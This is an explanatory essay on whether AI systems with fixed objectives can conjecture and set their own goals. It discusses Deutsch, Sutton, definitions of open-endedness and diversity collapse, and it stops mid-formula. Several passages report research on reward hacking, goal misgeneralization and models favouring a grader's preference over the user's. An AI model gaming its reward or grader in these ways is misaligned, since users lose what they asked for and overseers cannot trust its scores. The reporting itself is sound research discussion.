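# Open-ended conjecture and fixed objectives in AI systems

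## What it means for an objective to be fixed

In artificial intelligence, an objective is the criterion by which a system, or the process that builds it, counts one result as better than another. The objective is fixed when somebody sets it in advance and the system cannot revise it. Most AI systems have at least one fixed objective. Their developers pick a score, such as games won or words correctly predicted, and a computer adjusts the system until the score is high. The physicist David Deutsch, using a chess program as one example, argues that building a system this way removes the abilities that make something a thinker: guessing something new, playing for interest and inventing goals. Other researchers have tried to build systems that keep producing new things without any target. One system can have several objectives, so judging either the argument or the attempts requires care about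 which objective is meant.

### Training, reward and evolutionary search

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Drawing from those probabilities repeatedly produces writing. The program contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength called a weight. Training changes the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes.

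The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI development into stages. In pretraining, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which gives it a broad stock of patterns. In post-training, they refine the model. They may train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and each one receives a number, called the reward, that indicates how good it is. Training then makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly. Developers can also turn the finished model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser, and letting it work through long tasks. Users often give agents goals in ordinary language.

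Evolutionary search needs no neural network. A program keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies, discards some, and repeats. DarwinTunes, a project led by Robert MacCallum, applied this method to short loops of sound. As New Music USA's *DarwinTunes and Cultural Reductionism* recounts, almost 7,000 people rated the loops on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". The program bred the highest-rated loops and discarded the rest. The loops soon became recognisable music, with pleasant chords and rhythms, but then their evolution slowed. The team's paper, *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (2012), attributes the slowdown mostly to a loss of fidelity in copying.

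### Three places where an objective can sit

A program that writes melodies can have three objectives, any of which can be fixed while the others stay open. The first is its training score, which measures how well it predicts the next note in a collection of songs. The second is the rule that picks which melody to play from the twenty it drafts when it runs. The third is a goal the finished program may pursue over a whole session, such as writing a lullaby that a user has asked for.

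An objective can be fixed in a program's training score, its selection rule or its goal, and fixing one can leave the other two open to revision. Consider a program that composes music. If its makers fix the training score as next-note prediction, the program could still rewrite its own test for a good draft and pick its own projects, such as a waltz one day and an exercise on four notes the next. If the selection rule is fixed, so that the program discards every draft that leaves the key of C, it can still choose its projects and devise the exercises and scores for its next round of training. If the user will accept only a lullaby, the goal is fixed, but the test for drafts and the training could still be revised. A selection rule need not contain a target. Novelty search, for example, keeps candidates because they differ from earlier ones.

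Whether a system is "open" also depends on what one counts as part of it. In DarwinTunes, the listeners could change their taste from one evening to the next, so the project, including its listeners, had no fixed standard of good music, although the software played no part in setting the standard.

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built to play chords under a melody while a musician improvises it. They pretrained it on pop and folk songs, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for chords that fit the tune. When they trained it on that reward alone, the harmony was good but the chords varied little. One musician complained of such a version, "It just keeps giving me the same two chords." The reward already included a penalty for playing one chord more than four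 times in a row, but alternating between two chords avoids this penalty.

The remedy was to train a second network alongside the player, the network that chose the chords, to tell the player's chord sequences from those in the songs. The second network's output went into the reward, so the score changed as the player improved. Variety came back, but it disappeared again in simulations that left out the second network. In live sessions, 12 experienced musicians also rated the new version higher than the older one for speed of adaptation and for their sense of control. Yet an objective can stay fixed even when the score changes during training. Here the standard was still to fit the melody and resemble the songs. The second network only improved how that standard was enforced, and the player had no part in deciding what good accompaniment is.

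### Training by a score and pursuing it

Reward changes a system's weights during training, but the finished system need not contain anything that represents the reward. Training a system on a reward therefore does not establish that the system pursues it. An experiment can determine what the system does pursue.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only source of reward. During training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned just as much as seeking the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran skilfully past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced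 the problem, so the goal an agent ends up with depends on the situations it trained in as well as on the score. In a maze experiment, the team trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time by their count. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so the score did not determine which one the agent would follow.

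The opposite can also happen. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models act on their beliefs about the grader, meaning whatever does the scoring. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several points in a reinforcement-learning run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and the user or developer prefers another, and trained the second on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference between the two copies' behaviour measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the user's or developer's, and it tended to grow as the run went on. In a separate test, a late version was asked for a random odd number beside a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even ones, and it answered 4.

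So a model can come to pursue its reward to varying degrees, but neither the use of reinforcement learning nor the exploitation of a flaw in the score shows that it does. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can exploit a flaw through a narrow learned habit, without reasoning about the grader. The accompanist with two chords may be such a case.

A fixed training score does not by itself fix the goal of the finished system, which counts against Deutsch's argument. But the CoinRun agent also partly supports him, because it did not choose to run right in any sense relevant to his argument. It got that goal through an accident of level design and had no means of questioning it.

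### Conjecture

A conjecture is a guess that goes beyond what is known and is open to criticism. Say a composer guesses that her tune will hold together if it ends with the first phrase played backwards. No song she has heard does this. When she tries it, the reversed phrase stops on a note that sounds unfinished. She can keep the idea and fix the ending because she knows what the guess was meant to do and where it failed.

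Random variation involves no idea about why a change should work. A program that changes one note at random may produce something new, and selection may keep it, but a failed change gives little guidance about what to try next. DarwinTunes got from noise to pleasant music with random mutation and selection, which is more than one might expect. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a paper on whether the arts evolve cumulatively, relays the objection that the project is a poor model of musical history because real music owes more to guided transformation than to random mutation. Language models fall somewhere in between. Their outputs involve chance, but the probabilities come from an enormous body of human writing, so the variation is far from blind. Whether an output works as a conjecture depends largely on whether anything then criticises it and whether the criticism can change it.

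Zhu and Van Roy (2026) prove in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that an agent with only $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions never needs more than $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ of information to choose among them, however rich the world is. If the agent is choosing from a list of 1,024 finished melodies, for example, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to single out any one of them, and nothing it learns after that can improve the choice.

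The limit is less serious than it looks, because the list of options can be very long. There are more than $10^{44}$ tunes of 32 notes on 25 pitches, which is finite but far too many for anyone to write out, and every human songwriter works within some limit of this kind. In practice, choosing differs from conjecturing in that somebody else has already written down the options and one only has to pick.

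### A definition of open-endedness

One good guess does not make a system inventive for long. The usual term for a system that keeps going is "open-ended", and the most widely used formal definition comes from a Google DeepMind team, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a series of artifacts, which could be melodies, scientific papers or strategies for a game. An observer watches the series and tries to predict what comes later. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over chance. The system is novel if

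$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: stop the observer's learning at any moment, and take any later artifact. Further on there is always another that the observer would predict worse. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

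That is, for any artifact still to come, having seen more of the series always makes the prediction better. A system is open-ended, for that observer, when both conditions hold. With invented numbers, the errors of someone listening to an open-ended composer might look like this:

| Melodies heard so far | Error on melody 4 | Error on melody 5 | Error on melody 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
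| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Novelty is the rise along each row, and learnability is the fall down each column.

A screen that always shows the same picture fails because the observer predicts it perfectly after the first showing, so every entry is zero and nothing rises or falls. Television static also fails, even though no two frames are alike. The observer can learn that every shade is equally likely at every point, and its errors shrink as it learns this. But every frame is generated by the same random process, so on average a frame next year is no harder to predict than the next one, and the rows are flat. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that somebody keeps switching to a random new channel. Each switch may bring a surprise, but the observer can't use the old channels to predict the next one, so the columns do not fall.

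Whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. "Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" gives the example of a series of new aircraft designs. The series is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but not for a mouse, which could learn nothing from it, or for an alien with vast knowledge of flight, which would find nothing new in it. DeepMind's AdA agent, which practised on a stock of 25 billion game-like tasks, kept showing new skills for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off. The paper does not count the foundation models of 2024 (large models trained on broad data, such as language models) as open-ended, because an observer who can model a fixed set of training data will eventually find nothing new in their output. It acknowledges that retraining a model on new data, or giving it new context as it runs,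 weakens this argument.

The definition requires the observer's measure of error to stay fixed, and the observer must choose it without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, as Hughes and colleagues note, an observer could throw the artifacts away, make up its own series and call the system open-ended on that basis.

### Value, and who sets the goals

Neither inequality mentions whether the artifacts are any good. Zhu and Van Roy press this objection: an agent can produce strategies that are new and learnable for ever without getting better at anything. Their replacement starts from a reward. For each level of average reward $\rho$, they ask how much an agent must know about its world to reach it,

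$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the world, $\bar r_\theta(A)$ for the average reward of action $A$, and $I(\theta;A)$ for the information about those facts that the choice of action carries. A world is open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity growing in proportion to time. Their example amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch adds an unknown amount to the reward, on average minus one, and only about one in six does any good. Flipping switches at random loses, and there are always more to investigate.

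This brings value back, but with a drawback for anyone who shares Deutsch's concerns. The reward function is given as part of the problem, so the agent can learn about switches without end but can never conclude that something else would be more worth doing. The example does show that a fixed objective need not end learning.

The definition by Hughes and colleagues is equally compatible with a fixed goal. Their leading example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing against itself. Its strategies kept surprising human experts, who improved by studying them, yet its goal was always to win at Go. In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) adopt the same two inequalities, then describe open-ended AI as exploring without an explicit goal, unlike systems with fixed objectives. The inequalities do not imply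 the lack of an explicit goal, and AlphaGo is a counterexample. The paper is more careful elsewhere, noting that designers who specify no objective still build in incentives through how they structure the search.

Hughes and colleagues also define what is interesting by the observer's measure of error, and the observer normally stands outside the system. An agent that explores with no fixed goal has no outside observer to decide what is interesting. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) points out that such an agent has to apply some notion of the interesting by itself. The two inequalities do not supply one.

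## Deutsch's argument that a thinker cannot have a fixed goal

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch argues that every real thinker decides for itself what is worth pursuing, and that imposing a goal on one would cripple it. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for him means a program that can create explanations, as people do. He is sure such a program can exist. In an earlier essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he reasons that a general-purpose computer can emulate any physical object, including a brain, given enough time and memory. But he denies that developers can create an AGI by defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

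### From imitation to chess

Deutsch begins with an example of imitation. Someone cuts a groove in a piece of wood and puts dry kindling in it. An onlooker who wants to do the same with different wood has to guess what the groove is for, because copying the movements won't help. Most first guesses are wrong, so the onlooker also needs ways to find and fix mistakes. The philosopher Karl Popper held that all knowledge grows this way, through conjecture and criticism, as people invent explanations, look for faults in them and invent better ones. People have to come up with these explanations themselves, because experience can only expose their mistakes. The Oxford Martin School essay quotes Popper's remark that there is "no such thing as instruction from without".

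Many researchers would describe the onlooker's learning as Bayesian updating instead. The learner has a list of hypotheses $h_1, h_2, \dots$, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities when evidence $e$ arrives:

$$P(h_i\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h_i)\,P(h_i)}{\sum_j P(e\mid h_j)\,P(h_j)}.$$

Suppose the onlooker has thought of two explanations, that the man is decorating the wood and that he is sharpening a blade on it, and gives each 50%. Then the man adds the kindling. If a decorator would do that one time in ten and a sharpener one time in fifty, the formula raises the probability of decoration to 83%. In fact the man is making a fire, but the onlooker hasn't thought of that, and updating on more evidence won't add it to the list. The onlooker could reserve some probability for "something else", which would allow for the list being incomplete but wouldn't identify what is missing.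 This is why Deutsch says that updating can fine-tune guesses or choose among them but cannot create one.

In Deutsch's chess example, a program searches the finite but enormous tree of possible continuations from a position for a branch that ends in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. According to Deutsch, every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from better restricting the search to branches likely to reach that goal. He doesn't object to this as a way to build chess programs. But a general intelligence, he argues, could choose not to win. It could abandon a winning line halfway through because another continuation looked more interesting, or it could invent a new game. In his view, a chess program works by being unable to have such ideas.

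The chess program has no way to conclude that winning is not what matters, so the example is strong as an argument about goals. It is weaker as an argument about methods, because AlphaGo's strategies showed that a program with a narrow goal can still be quite inventive about how to reach it.

Deutsch thinks people change their objectives all the time, because objectives are ideas and thinkers revise them along with their other ideas. On Sana's podcast episode *David Deutsch*, he gives the example of a gardener, who has no fixed idea of what a garden is and keeps conjecturing what this one should be while working on it. Someone might set out to grow a lawn, notice how well moss grows under the trees, and end up with a moss garden she likes better, which a program that scored her on grass coverage would record as a failure.

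If a thinker revises its goals, no fixed criterion determines which output is right for a given input, so Deutsch concludes that a developer has nothing to test against. The Turing test, in which a judge converses with a program and tries to tell whether it is a person, needs a judge who can already think. A program that keeps the judge unsure for longer also need not be any closer to being a person. He considers a test for disobedience even worse, and compares it to compulsory disobedience lessons with an exam and extra credit for pupils who don't attend. In his view, developers will therefore have to stop training to a testable objective. In *The Deutsch Files I*, an interview with the investor Naval, co-host Brett Hall says one consequence is that a future ChatGPT that refused to chat might be an AGI, but its programmers would discard it as a failure.

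Even if a finished thinker revises its goals, it doesn't follow that training on a fixed objective can't produce one. The argument also needs the premise that the objective used to build a system stays in the system as a limit on what it can consider. That is true of a chess program whose code searches for checkmate, but not of trained networks in general. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coin that had been its only source of reward.

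Deutsch offers historical evidence that rewards and punishments close minds. He argues that early humans could already think, yet invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. He attributes this to cultures that trained children so thoroughly in conformity that adults no longer aspired to anything new. But nobody has records of those childhoods, and he infers the suppression largely from the stasis it is supposed to explain. Small populations are an obvious alternative explanation. He grants that population matters but denies that it has ever been the biggest factor, contrasting ancient Athens with the rest of the world at the time. Even if he is right, his evidence comes from cultures that punished novelty, and rewarding novelty might have quite different effects.

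### Altman's question about quantum gravity

On 24 September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test for true AGI to Deutsch in person. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, Altman asked whether it would be enough if a future GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, the theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics, and could tell the story of how it did so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

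Deutsch had already allowed in the 2019 essay that people would know an AGI when they saw one, so this is less of a retreat than it sounds from the view that nobody can test for thinking. He claimed that this ability won't help anyone to build one. Altman's test fits that description rather well. It is somewhat useful for recognising a finished thinker, but it would probably fail as a training objective, since developers could reward a model for telling convincing stories about why it chose a problem, and the model could copy many such stories from scientists' memoirs.

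Deutsch gives more weight to a thinker's own story than to the physics it produces. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he describes human thinking as "primarily about choosing motivations", and as different in kind from turning prompts into output. By late 2026, AI systems had helped to produce a candidate framework for quantising gravity, but human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

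Deutsch once accepted a harder test that did not involve motives. While explaining to Naval that chatbots do arithmetic without knowing what multiplication is, he said, "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong." On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the conjecture that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

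Deutsch could point to Alpöge's part in the work. He could also side with De Toffoli and Duede, who define a proof in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* as something that gives people insight and understanding. But his condition contained neither exception, and the simplest reading is that he underestimated what such systems could do. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, accuses a colleague of moving the goalposts by objecting that no AI has yet posed a question as good as Riemann's. That complaint would be unfair to Deutsch, because choosing one's own problems was already central to his essay seven years earlier.

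### Sutton's case for giving machines a goal

Deutsch uses language models daily and admires them, but he told Sana that they are heading in "almost the opposite" direction from AGI. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, is also sceptical of them, for nearly the reverse of Deutsch's reason. In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded speech from June 2026, Sutton retells an old joke about a referee who finds a paper both novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He thinks this describes generative AI, meaning systems that learn from many examples to produce more like them. Their output is good when it follows the examples, because the examples were good, but it departs from them only by chance. He sees no harm in this for most uses, since nobody wants a summary to add new facts, but he considers it a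 devastating limitation for science and mathematics.

According to Sutton, such a system lacks a step of discovery. Discovery requires variation, evaluation of the variants, and retention of the best. Generative models vary their output, but supervised learning (training on examples of the right answer) gives them no way to evaluate it as they run, so a good new idea "flickers into existence" and disappears. A person who makes twenty pictures with an image generator and keeps one supplies the missing evaluation, so the person and the program together make a discovery. In more important cases, the evaluation comes from an explicit goal, such as a checkmate or a valid proof. Sutton adds that the variation must be partly blind. A good scientist doesn't choose theories at random, but if she already knew where the answer lay, finding it would not be a discovery.

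A language model draws at random from probabilities it has learned from data, so every output is both random and based on data. Deutsch is therefore wrong to claim that each output must be only one or the other. A program that has learned from thousands of songs how notes tend to follow one another can produce a good tune that nobody has heard before. This leaves Deutsch with the weaker claim that the program has no way to identify which of its tunes are good.

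Even the weaker claim needs qualification, because a network can learn to evaluate from examples, as the second network in Wu and colleagues' accompaniment system did. A language model can also criticise its own draft when a user asks it to. Supervised learning does not rule out such criticism, though its reliability depends on the model and the task.

Sutton also lists Claude Code, a programming agent built around a language model, among the systems that have found things both novel and good. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026), an unsigned commentary, emphasizes this example. It argues that a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again has all the steps he requires. His conclusion therefore holds at most for a model on its own, and little can be inferred from it about the systems that people build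 from one. Sutton allows for this in the speech, saying that some language models have additions that take them beyond supervised learning. By 2026 this is true of nearly all the leading models, which go through reinforcement learning after pretraining.

Some of his defenders reply that such training adds evaluation but little variation. As The Context explains, a model must produce an answer before the reward can strengthen it, so training may mostly raise the probability of answers the model would already have given occasionally. Experiments on the model are needed to determine how far this is true.

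Sutton ends by urging researchers to share their goals with machines, and he says that full autonomy requires an explicit goal that somebody gives the system. Deutsch would call such a system a capable tool but deny that it thinks. But both men hold that good ideas come from guessing and then rejecting most of the guesses, and Sutton's steps are close to Popper's trial and elimination of error. They disagree about whether the standard for rejecting a guess can stay fixed.

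### One selection rule that produced inventive minds

Natural selection seems to follow a single fixed rule, keeping whatever leaves more descendants. Yet it produced people, who compose music and sometimes decide not to have children. If a fixed rule could produce thinkers who choose their own goals, a fixed training objective might too.

Deutsch's best answer appears in a later conversation with Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*. He grants that evolution creates real novelty, such as flight in pterodactyls, whose ancestors could not fly. But evolution must proceed by small changes, each of which must leave an animal that can survive. It could never produce a system for deflecting asteroids, because impacts come millions of years apart and a partial system would be useless in between. Explanations let people skip such intermediate steps. An engineer can consider making wings out of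 paper and reject the idea without building them.

This is a good account of why thinking outdoes evolution, but it doesn't answer the objection that a fixed rule built the minds that can make those jumps. Deutsch's further answer is that evolution never selected for innovation. In his view, creativity spread because it helped people absorb the culture around them, and they only later used it to improve that culture. That supports his doubts about testing for thinking directly. But it also means that selection for one thing can produce a mind capable of something quite different, which is a problem for his view that developers should give up fixed objectives altogether.

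Deutsch considers whether an AGI could evolve from ape-like programs in a virtual world. He objects that the experiment would involve vast suffering and that nobody knows how to stop it from ending in a static culture. Those are serious reasons not to try it, but neither shows that it couldn't work.

### Whether reward is enough

The most direct denial of Deutsch's view is *Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton. According to AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), its hypothesis is that maximising total reward may be enough to understand intelligence and its associated abilities. The idea is that earning a simple reward can require many abilities in a complicated world. An animal rewarded only for eating still has to find food, remember where it hid some and work out what its rivals will do.

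Deutsch had attacked this kind of view nine years earlier in the Oxford Martin School essay. There he compares the idea of a machine that translates rewards and punishments into ideas to attempts to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours. His point is that a reward carries very little content. A student who gets 3 out of 10 for an essay can't learn from the mark what a better essay would be, or even which paragraph went wrong.

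Defenders of reward can accept that a reward carries little information. On their account, the learner produces the ideas and the reward only determines which ones survive, much as experiments do in Popper's account of science. A learner may also build a model of the world that gives it far more information about a failure than the reward does. The learner must therefore produce the ideas and work out most of why they fail, but the limits of the reward don't settle whether it can do so.

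Another weakness of the hypothesis helps Deutsch more. Any course of behaviour maximises some reward, because somebody can write one that gives one point for each action in it and nothing for any other. Even the gardener who gave up her lawn maximises a reward of this kind, although nobody could have written it down before she changed her mind. The hypothesis is therefore substantial only if it means that a reward people can specify in advance would produce general intelligence. Evolution is encouraging evidence for this, but it took billions of years, and in 2021 nobody had an artificial example.

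In the interview with Sana, Deutsch says that adding 357 to 753 in one's head has a well-defined objective and is mindless. He counts much of what people do as applying existing knowledge, which needs no creativity. A reward may be enough for all of that. His argument is about the remaining cases, where part of the problem is finding out what would count as success.

### A prior that already contains every hypothesis

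The onlooker who never thought of fire had a list of two hypotheses. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed in the 1960s to start with all of them. Treat each computer program $h$ that outputs predictions as a hypothesis, and give it the weight

$$w(h)=2^{-\ell(h)},$$

where $\ell(h)$ is the program's length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple hypotheses start ahead. If no program is the beginning of a longer one, the weights add up to at most one and can serve as probabilities. Evidence then shifts them by the same formula as before. Every hypothesis that a computer can express is on this list from the outset, including any that Darwin or Einstein would later think of, provided that a program can state it. So it seems that a Bayesian never has to invent anything.

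In the conversation with Naval, Deutsch answers that *On the Origin of Species* is in the space of all hundred-page books, but Darwin did not find it by searching that space, and nobody could. The size of the space supports his claim. With 2,000 characters to a page and 30 possible symbols, there are $30^{200{,}000}$ such books, a number with more than 295,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's full calculation in any case, because some programs run for ever without producing their next prediction, and no general method identifies them all.

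A list that contains an idea is therefore very different from a procedure that finds it. But this answer changes Deutsch's claim. "Bayesian updating cannot generate new guesses" sounded like a claim about logic, but for a universal prior it becomes a claim about how much computation the search takes. A system can reduce that computation by learning where good ideas tend to be and skipping nearly all of the list, as Darwin presumably did. Deutsch himself says that nobody knows how people do this, so he can't rule out that a trained generator does something similar.

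Better search would not remove another difference between the list and a thinker. Solomonoff's method ranks hypotheses by their predictions and their length. If two programs make exactly the same predictions forever, no evidence can distinguish them, even if one describes planets that attract each other and the other is a table of lights in the sky with a rule for extending it. Deutsch wants to know which of them describes what is really there. We can hope that the shorter program will often be the better explanation, but that depends on the world and the choice of programming language. The method provides no way to question its own standard, so Deutsch's charge that the objective is fixed seems to me correct here.

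### Where the standards come from

If every objective is open to revision, the thinker needs a standard for judging which revisions are improvements. That standard looks like another objective. Either it is fixed, in which case the thinker has a fixed objective, or revising it requires a further standard, and so on without end.

Deutsch replies, following Popper, that there is no criterion of truth, and that people make progress without one. They criticise an idea by their current standards, and may later criticise those standards using what they have learned. A composer might reject a chord because it breaks a rule of harmony, and a year later reject the rule because a piece she loves breaks it. Both judgements rely on a standard, but neither requires one that permanently outranks the others.

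In a computer running a program, something does stay the same, if only the way the processor carries out instructions. But a processor adds numbers and moves data without preferring any result, so the regress can end in a mechanism that isn't a criterion of success. Calling whatever the mechanism ends up preferring its real objective, as a critic might, would make the word useless to a designer, because everything has an objective in that sense, for the same reason that every course of behaviour maximises some reward.

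Deutsch also has a more ambitious but less convincing answer. He told Naval that nobody can define creativity, because a definition would set up a formal system and confine the creative program within it. His example is a program that knew only the standard axioms of arithmetic, which he says could never produce Gödel's theorem. The theorem says that if those axioms are consistent, some arithmetical statement can be neither proved nor refuted from them. But a coded version of that whole conditional statement can be proved from the axioms. If the axioms are consistent, their consistency can't be proved from them. A program also doesn't have to stick to one set of axioms, any more than a mathematician does.

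The answer also conflicts with his other views. An AGI would itself be a definite program, so if following definite rules were enough to confine a mind, AGI would be impossible, and he is certain that it is possible. When Sana's hosts asked what would count as a sign of AGI, he said a theory of what characterises one, good enough for somebody to write the program, which would be a definition of some kind. The two statements are consistent only if he means that no list of correct outputs can define creativity, but an explanation of how it works could.

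### What nobody can prove about a thinker

Deutsch ends the 2019 essay's account of AGI by claiming that, even if the program is deterministic, no one can prove from its initial state what it will never think without running it. He gives no proof. The obvious starting point for one is Turing's 1936 theorem that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish.

The theorem does support a version of the claim, which is that no single method can predict the thoughts of every AGI from every starting state. Suppose a method could determine, for any starting state of an AGI and any idea, whether the AGI would ever have that idea. For any program, an AGI could start with the firm intention of working through it step by step, and of multiplying two particular fifty-digit numbers if and only if the program finishes. If the AGI keeps to its intention and has unlimited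 memory, it will think of the product if the program finishes and not otherwise. The method could then be used to determine whether each program finishes, and Turing showed that no method can do this for every program.

However, Deutsch's claim is about each AGI, and the theorem does not prove a claim that strong. Even though no method works for all programs, it is easy to prove things about many of them. For example, a program that starts at zero and keeps adding two will provably never print an odd number. For some other programs, such claims can't be proved or disproved from a given set of axioms, but nothing shows that every thinker must be one of those programs.

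Such unprovability is also not a mark of thought. Suppose a short program works through the consequences of some strong set of axioms, looking for a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program will never find one, but by Gödel's work this cannot be proved from the axioms themselves. Relative to those axioms, the program has the property that Deutsch describes without understanding anything.

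The phrase "short of running it" is also a problem, because running a program can show that it does think of something, but can't show that it never will if the program can run forever. A real computer has finite memory, so a deterministic program on it must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state, and running it until then would show whether it ever has the thought. This is impractical, since even one kilobyte of memory has about $10^{2466}$ possible states. Finite memory does allow some trivial proofs, such as that a machine will never hold a thought too large to fit in its memory, but Deutsch would answer that an AGI could buy more.

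A harder case for Deutsch is a program designed to delete any plan containing a certain instruction before considering it. One can prove that this program will never consider such a plan. Deutsch would say that it is not an AGI, because an AGI must be able to consider any idea. That makes his claim true partly by definition, since no theorem establishes that a program with a provable restriction could not create explanations about everything else.

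Deutsch later told Naval, in 2024, that nobody can prove anything about AGI without first having a theory of it. That must also apply to a proof that nothing can be proved about AGI.

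## How training narrows a language model's guesses, and how to keep them varied

The trial and error that Deutsch and Sutton describe depends on the generator, the part of a system that produces candidates, because selection can only keep what the generator produces. In many current AI systems, the generator is a language model that developers have trained in several stages, each with its own fixed score. The later stages, called post-training, usually make the answers much better but also much more alike. Researchers call this loss of variety "diversity collapse".

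### What next-token training can reach

A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so strictly speaking no text is out of its reach. The score used in pretraining doesn't rule out originality either. The probability of a whole text $s$ is the product of the probabilities of its pieces (called tokens), each given the pieces before it:

$$p(s)=\prod_i p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}).$$

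A model that predicted every next token perfectly would therefore produce each text as often as the process it learned from, including texts missing from its training data. But networks have difficulty learning to do this from a limited number of examples.

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, illustrate the difficulty with a pun: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer needs it before choosing the shoes and the spies. The researchers turned this into a task with invented parents, each with a set of children. The model sees examples that list two siblings and then their parent, and has to produce new ones like them.

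The easy way to do this is to choose a parent first and then two of its children. With 100 parents and 50 children each, that requires learning 5,000 parent-child facts. During training, though, the network is always given both siblings before it predicts the parent, so it can look up the parent they share. Once it has learned this shortcut, the training score doesn't reward it for planning the parent in advance. Instead, it has to learn which sibling can follow which, and there are about 250,000 such pairs.

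The team also tested two other tasks, in which the model had to produce triangles from a network of points it had memorised, or lists of links that form a circle or a line when rearranged. The score was the share of outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. A model with two billion parameters scored nearly five times as high on the sibling and triangle tasks when the researchers trained it partly to predict all the tokens of an answer at once. Without that training, it had failed mostly by repeating its training examples. Diffusion models, which start from a blank text and fill it in over several passes, also scored higher than next-token models of similar size.

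A model's answers normally vary because each token is drawn at random. Nagarajan and colleagues then tried adding randomness to the input, a method called seed-conditioning. They put a meaningless random string, or seed, in front of every training example and gave the trained model new seeds. The model produced varied, original answers even when it always picked the most likely next token. The researchers don't know why this works. They conjecture that a seed lets the network select one idea before it generates any text, so that it doesn't have to process many partly formed ideas at once.

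All this is evidence that next-token training needs more data than it should, though Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as the data grow. Their tasks are tiny, and the same change brought only a slight gain when they tried it on summaries of news articles. They also left out models that write notes before answering. If such a model writes "sneakers" in its notes, it has the punchline before it starts the joke. They doubt that this is an efficient way to search, since the model might have to write out a huge number of candidates, but they did not test that.

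### Why a reward favours one answer

Pretraining at least pushes a model to match a wide spread of texts. The usual objective in reinforcement learning contains nothing about spread. If the model gives answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and that answer earns reward $r(y)$, the expected reward is

$$J=\sum_y p(y)\,r(y).$$

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the highest reward, and it reaches that maximum when all the probability is on answers with that reward. If one lullaby scores better than all the others, the optimum is to play it every time. If ten lullabies tie for best, every way of dividing all the probability among them gives the same $J$, so playing only one of them is still optimal.

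Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training drifts towards a single answer even in a tie. In a simple model where training always moves in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, the odds between two answers change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j,$$

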